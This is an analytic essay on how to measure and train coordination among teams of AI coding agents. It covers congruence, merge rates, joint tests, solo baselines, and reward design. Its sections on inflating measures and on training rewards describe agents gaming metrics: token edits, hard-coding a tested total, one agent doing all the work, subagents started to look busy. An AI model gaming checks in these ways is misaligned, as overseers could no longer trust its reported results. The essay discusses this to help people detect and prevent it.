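Results for pairs may not carry over to large teams either. An agent in a team of 80 first has to find out which of the other 79 matter to its work, whereas an agent in a pair has only one possible partner. Larger teams can also fail in ways that pairs can't. When Paliskara and colleagues had agents share a budget for computing jobs, 66 percent of Sonnet 5 agents took at least one action in teams of four, compared with 10 percent in teams of sixteen. The scenarios differed between team sizes, so size may not be the only reason for the drop.

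Joint tests can also miss faults in cases they don't cover. Suppose the shop's agents agree to round once per transaction. A test in which a customer buys ten sessions and returns all ten at once passes, because the shop charges £135.72 and refunds £135.72. But a customer who returns the sessions one at a time gets £13.57 back each time, or £135.70 in total. That is two pence too little, even though the price, invoice and refund agents all followed the rule.

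## Which measures together would expose a team that has withdrawn?

A failed joint test shows that a program doesn't work, but not why. The agents may have collided or withdrawn, or the task may have been too hard for them. An observer has to combine joint success with other measures to tell these cases apart.

### Four teams, six measures

The table below is an invented illustration. Three of the teams each have 12 pairs of agents whose parts depend on each other, and the independent team has none. A single agent given all of any one team's tasks would succeed in 85 percent of runs. The coordinating team agreed on its interfaces in writing and then kept to separate files, so its repository looks much like the withdrawn team's. "Overlap" is the share of pairs of pull requests that touch the same code.

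| Team | Merge rate | Overlap | Conflicts given overlap | Code sharing | Congruence | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colliding | 40% | 40 of 100 | 24 of 40 | 0.30 | 3 of 12 | 30% |
| Independent | 95% | 4 of 100 | 1 of 4 | 0.02 | 0 of 0 | 85% |
| Withdrawn | 95% | 4 of 100 | 1 of 4 | 0.02 | 3 of 12 | 30% |
| Coordinating | 95% | 4 of 100 | 1 of 4 | 0.02 | 11 of 12 | 85% |

Merge rate, overlap and code sharing each distinguish the colliding team from the other three teams, but they are identical for those three. The rate of conflict when work overlaps doesn't separate those three either, and it may not distinguish the colliding team. One conflict in four pairs is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 5 to 70 percent, which includes the colliding team's 60 percent.

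Joint success distinguishes working programs from broken ones, but not the colliding team from the withdrawn one or the independent team from the coordinating one. Congruence is the most informative column because only the colliding and withdrawn teams have the same value.

Congruence and the merge rate together separate all four teams. No single measure does, and any combination that does must include congruence, because it is the only measure that differs between the independent and coordinating teams.

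Real teams also need a joint test, because agents can be in contact without agreeing, as in the eight-step invoice chain. Congruence helps identify teams that withdrew but were lucky, whose programs work even though few of the required pairs of agents had any contact. The practical minimum is therefore the merge rate, congruence, and joint success compared with the solo baseline. This is an inference from what each measure counts, and nobody has tested the combination on real teams.

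Code sharing isn't one of these measures. Low sharing should count against a team only if its agents' parts depend heavily on each other and the team succeeds less often than a single agent doing the same work. Without dependencies, the agents had no need to share. If the team does as well as a single agent, it has either settled its interfaces some other way or been lucky. Even when both conditions hold, the observer should check that each part passes its own tests, since a team can also fall short because one agent wrote bad code. For Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports merge rates and code sharing but nothing that would show whether either condition holds.

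### An evaluation in steps

Each step below has a precedent or follows from an earlier result, but no published study seems to combine them all.

The observer should know the dependencies between tasks before the agents start, which is easiest in a small project built for the purpose. *ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of developers who direct several coding agents at once, used two such projects, a dating app and a shopping app. Each had two tasks that required changes to the same file, two where one depended on the other, and two that were independent. In a project like this, agents can collide, withdraw, or work separately without harm. The participants didn't have to merge anything, so a test of agent teams would need to add that step.

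Next, the observer gives only one agent a fact that another needs. In the shop, the instructions could give the rounding rule only to the price agent. The rule should be unusual, such as rounding down to a tenth of a penny, because two agents running on the same model might both guess an ordinary one. *SWEET-RL* (2025) used a similar design with one agent and a simulated human. The agent had to write a Python function of up to 50 lines from a general description, and it could get the missing details only by asking the simulated human, in at most ten exchanges.

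The test is invalid if the other agents' instructions reveal the fact, so somebody has to check them. Mediratta and colleagues used a model to find task descriptions that mentioned the other agent's task, files or tests, rejected any pair containing one, and reviewed the remaining pairs by hand.

The evaluation also needs a solo baseline, in which one agent has all the facts. Anthropic used one in an experiment that didn't involve code. Groups of four agents chose between two options, for example in hiring or buying property. The facts all four agents knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only one agent knew favoured the right one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85 percent of episodes, and groups of other models in 17 to 36 percent. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the groups that chose wrongly did so because they didn't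 pool their facts.

The single agent and the team should work under the same conditions. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* compared three coding tools with and without sub-agents, keeping the model, prompt, environment and time limit the same. But several agents can use more tokens in an hour than one can, so it makes sense to repeat the comparison with an equal token budget.

A team with independent tasks is also useful as a comparison, because working in a team can lower the score even if no part depends on another. The loss that comes from the dependencies is roughly:

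loss from dependencies = (solo − team, dependent tasks) − (solo − team, independent tasks)

The withdrawn team in the table scored 55 points below the solo baseline. If the independent team had scored 75 percent instead of 85, ten of those points would probably be an ordinary loss from teamwork and 45 would come from the dependencies. This split is valid only if the two sets of tasks are about equally hard.

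Because repeated runs differ so much, a few runs can reveal only a large fall in success. Ten to fifteen runs of each arrangement are usually enough to detect a fall from 85 to 30 percent, but detecting a fall from 85 to 70 percent takes about 120 of each.

During each run, the observer records every message, read and edit, and when it happened. Mediratta and colleagues used a model to label the content of each conversation, without giving it the run's result, and compared its labels with human ones. A reader who knows that a run failed might be too quick to find a misunderstanding in it.

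The log should also include work that leaves no trace in the code. When Lyu and colleagues merely allowed a main agent to delegate, it wrote the code itself and used subagents only to examine the original program. A record of authorship alone would omit those subagents. When the researchers asked for parallel work, the subagents wrote and repaired modules and the main agent combined them.

The observer then combines the parts and runs the joint tests. The observer has to fix the method of combining them in advance because it can change the score considerably. Mediratta and colleagues found that when agents on open-weight models didn't know about each other, 9 percent of contradictory pairs passed with Git alone and 19 percent passed when a small model resolved the conflicts.

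Finally, the observer changes one interface late in the run, for example by telling only the price agent that the shop now rounds each item. *A Survey on Code Generation with LLM-based Agents* (2025) describes SyncMind, a related test of how agents notice and recover when shared code has changed without their knowledge. The table shows what could happen in the shop.

| After the rule changes | Do the totals match? | Likely explanation |
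|---|---|---|
| Only the price agent changes its code | No | Nobody passed on the change |
| The price agent tells the invoice agent, which changes its own code | Yes | The agents coordinate through messages |
| The price agent changes both files | Yes | One agent takes responsibility for the interface |
| The invoice already calls the price agent's rounding function | Yes, without a change to the invoice | The agents settled the interface in the code |

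A late change also reveals whether agents matched only by luck. Two agents that happened to choose the same rule at the start will no longer match unless one passes the change on to the other or both use the same function. But counting only how many agents edited their files would give the worst score to the shared function, which is the best design.

### How agents can inflate the measures

An agent can raise most of these figures without coordinating, whether it means to or not. If it makes ten changes to its own files and then adds a comment to each of ten files that teammates own, its cross-ownership edit rate rises from 0 to 50 percent. One way to find such token edits is to undo each cross-ownership edit and rerun the joint tests. If every test still passes, either the edit settled nothing or the tests don't cover what it settled, and someone reading the edit can decide which.

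Approvals are just as easy to produce. The log shows whether a reviewer opened the changed file and the file that depends on it, but an agent can open a file and overlook the line that matters. A stronger check is to put a known mismatch, such as an invoice that rounds each session, into a few pull requests and count how many the reviewers catch.

Message counts are especially poor evidence of coordination. In Mediratta and colleagues' experiment, both agents sent messages in at least 94 percent of the runs where they could. Each run had one pair that needed to coordinate, so a congruence score based on messages would average at least 0.94. Yet agents with ordinary messaging failed on most of the contradictory pairs.

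The number of agents working at once can mislead in the same way. *SwarmBench* (2026) compared the average number of subagents running at once with the time saved by working in parallel. Kimi K2.5, a model from Moonshot AI, ran the most subagents at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number.

Joint success is harder to inflate, but a weak test makes it possible. If the only test checks that ten sessions cost £135.72, an agent can pass it by hard-coding that total without changing the rounding. A better test compares the price page with the invoice for every order from one session to 50. The withdrawn team's shop fails this test for all orders of three or more sessions. The test contains no expected figure to copy, but somebody should also check that the matching totals are correct.

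A team can also pass a good joint test without teamwork if one agent does everything. Only the log of who did what would show this.

### Reading authorship from version history

Measuring code sharing and ownership requires knowing who wrote each line. The usual tool is Git's "blame" command, which lists the last commit to change each line of a file and that commit's author. However, the last agent to change a line is not always the one that worked out what the line should do.

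Reformatting alone can change the code sharing scores. Suppose the price agent and the invoice agent each wrote all of their own file, so both score 0. The invoice agent then replaces tabs with spaces on half of the lines in the price file, and the blame command now attributes those lines to it. The price agent's score rises to 0.5 and the invoice agent's to about 0.17, although the two totals still differ. If the invoice agent reformats the whole file, the blame command attributes no lines to the price agent, and the formula for its score gives 0 ÷ 0.

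Git's blame command can ignore changes in spacing and trace lines moved or copied from another file. Without these options, an agent that splits a large file in two gets credit for every line it moved. Even with them, an agent that renames a variable throughout a file gets credit for every line that contains the name. An agent that repairs a program by deleting a faulty line gets no credit, because the command lists only lines that still exist.

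The name on a commit can also be wrong or incomplete. Git records both an author and a committer for each commit. In Meneely's example, a Linux developer submits a change and a colleague adds it to the repository, so the developer is the author and the colleague is the committer. If a planner merges every agent's work, an observer who used the committer field would wrongly conclude that the planner wrote the whole program. If all the agents use the same account, every file appears to have one author, and measured code sharing is zero for the whole team. Some projects also "squash" a branch's commits into one, which can credit a single agent with lines that several agents wrote.

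An evaluation can avoid most of these errors by giving each agent its own account and keeping the agents' edit logs. The observer can then compare the logs with the version history and correct the history where they differ.

### Do links in the code match real collaboration?

Researchers often use version history to build a developer network that links people who changed the same file. In *Socio-Technical Developer Networks*, Meneely and Williams (2011) tested whether these links match what developers report. They linked two developers if both had changed the same source file within a month. They also asked 124 developers of the Linux kernel, the programming language PHP and the network traffic analyzer Wireshark to name their closest collaborators.

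The links were statistically associated with the developers' answers, but many collaborators had no direct link. Meneely's dissertation gives the figures for each project and the size of each network, so we can calculate what share of all developer pairs were linked.

| Project | Named collaborators with a direct link | All pairs with a direct link |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 53% | 3% |
| PHP | 43% | 17% |
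| Wireshark | 84% | 54% |

More than half of all Wireshark pairs had a link, so a link there is weak evidence of who works with whom, even though the network appeared to work best for that project. In the Linux kernel, named collaborators were about 16 times as likely to have a link as pairs in general. The true difference may be smaller, because very active developers have more links and are probably also more likely to be named.

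The percentages of named collaborators also leave out 87 of the 460 people that developers named (19 percent), because they had made no changes recorded in the version history. Many of them were organisers or had other roles outside development. A planner that settles interfaces but writes no code would also be missing from an agent team's network.

The survey couldn't show how many links were false. Developers named only their closest collaborators and might have forgotten others, so two linked developers may have worked together even if neither named the other. Meneely concludes that a developer network is an approximation.

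The window was one month because even frequent contributors to these projects sometimes made no changes for weeks. Meneely recommends choosing the window separately for each project. Anthropic's game teams worked for 12 hours, so a one-month window would link any two agents that ever changed the same file. An hour or less might be more suitable, though nobody seems to have tested this.

*Validity of network analyses in Open Source Projects* examined networks with missing links and with messages in the wrong order. These errors changed the networks, but measures of how central each person was stayed stable. Congruence is more sensitive to missing links because it depends on specific pairs. If the link between the price agent and the invoice agent is missing, the observer gets the wrong answer about the interface that matters most, even if the network correctly shows which agents are central.

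A quick counterpart to the survey, also untested, is to ask each agent separately how it thinks the other's code rounds money and compare the answers with the code. Agents may invent an answer, so a correct one doesn't prove that they coordinated. But if the price agent and the invoice agent describe different rules, they have not agreed on the interface, however many messages they exchanged.

### Rewarding these measures in training

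In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever behaviour received a high reward. If the reward were the merge rate, the withdrawn, independent and coordinating teams in the table would all score 95 percent. If the reward also penalised messages, the withdrawn team would score higher than a team that talked and had the same merge rate, so training would probably teach withdrawal. A reward for code sharing could instead teach agents to make needless edits to each other's files, because that is the easiest way to raise the score. Both predictions are inferences, and no published experiment seems to have tested either on coding teams.

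The published work of 2025 and 2026 mostly rewards other things. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 to divide work among subagents, and noticed that the main agent could fail by doing everything itself or by starting subagents just to appear busy. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* describes a reward that combines a bonus for starting subagents, a bonus for subtasks that the subagents finish, and a score for the final result. The second bonus was meant to discourage useless subagents. According to an article on Hugging Face, also called *Kimi K2.5*, both bonuses shrank to zero during training, so that in the end only the result counted. Moonshot AI trained only the main agent, because otherwise it would have been hard to tell whether bad instructions or bad work had caused a failure.

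This is a sensible precaution against inflated measures, but it doesn't deal with interfaces. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) lists training tasks such as searching many independent sources, analysing long documents and downloading large numbers of files. Most of these tasks can probably be split into parts that hardly depend on each other. Such tasks can teach a model when to divide up work, but not how two agents should agree on a rounding rule.

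In *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two small models to summarise the same text, one briefly and the other in detail, and gave them a single shared reward. The reward depended on the lengths of the two summaries, how many words they had in common and how many linking words they used, with less credit for each additional linking word. After training, the pair earned 94.5 percent of the maximum reward, compared with 23.2 percent for an untrained pair that also worked in parallel and 22.3 percent for an untrained pair that exchanged drafts. The trained agents wrote at the same time and without seeing each other's summaries, so they had learned to write summaries that fit together without exchanging messages. But the score reflects only the features the reward counted, and a model can add "however" and "therefore" to a summary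 without making it more coherent.

*Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (Qiu, Xu and Yue, 2025) used a joint reward for writing and coding that balanced quality, speed and coordination overhead. Its agents passed 74.6 percent of the coding tests. Penalizing coordination discourages pointless messages, but it also rewards silence unless the tests check the interfaces. If asking a question loses an agent 0.05 points and the tests never compare the two totals, the agent scores higher by not asking about the rounding rule.

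A shared reward also pays agents that contribute nothing. One remedy is to reward each agent for the difference it makes, as in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026). In its simplest form, the idea is:

an agent's credit = the team's score − the team's score without that agent's contribution

If the price agent and the invoice agent agree on a rule and the shop works, removing either agent's part breaks the shop, so both get full credit. If they withdraw and the shop fails, removing either part changes nothing, so neither gets credit. But the credit depends entirely on the joint test, so a pair that withdraws also gets full credit if the test ignores rounding.

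*CoRe-Code* (2026) uses the solo baseline in training. It rewards a planning agent for useful plans and a coding agent for carrying them out correctly, and measures the gain from collaboration against the coding agent working alone. This could discourage plans that add nothing, although a planner and a coder don't have to make two separately written pieces of code work together.

SWEET-RL's reward is simpler. The agent received 1 or 0 depending on how the finished function did on ten hidden tests, and nothing for asking questions. The task description left out details needed to pass the tests, so the agent had a reason to ask, but only for information it could use. The same kind of reward would suit coding teams with planted facts.

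Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that companies would train agents to coordinate "without stepping on each other's toes". It described splitting work between different files as a workaround, and predicted that agents would also share context and what they had learned. A reward that measured only whether agents avoided interfering with each other would teach them to split up the files habitually.

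Mediratta and colleagues suggest using their pairs of tasks to train agents to negotiate interfaces and decide who edits what, with the joint tests as the reward. But if one agent could manage the work alone, rewarding only joint success would let it do both tasks while the other did nothing, as happened with some of their agents. Using tasks too large for one agent to finish in the time allowed would make this strategy fail. Including some independent tasks would also keep agents from learning to send messages even when they don't need to.

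It would be wise to keep congruence, code sharing and message counts out of any training reward and use them only to check what the agents have learned. If training rewards one of these measures, a rise in it may mean only that the agents have learned to raise it.
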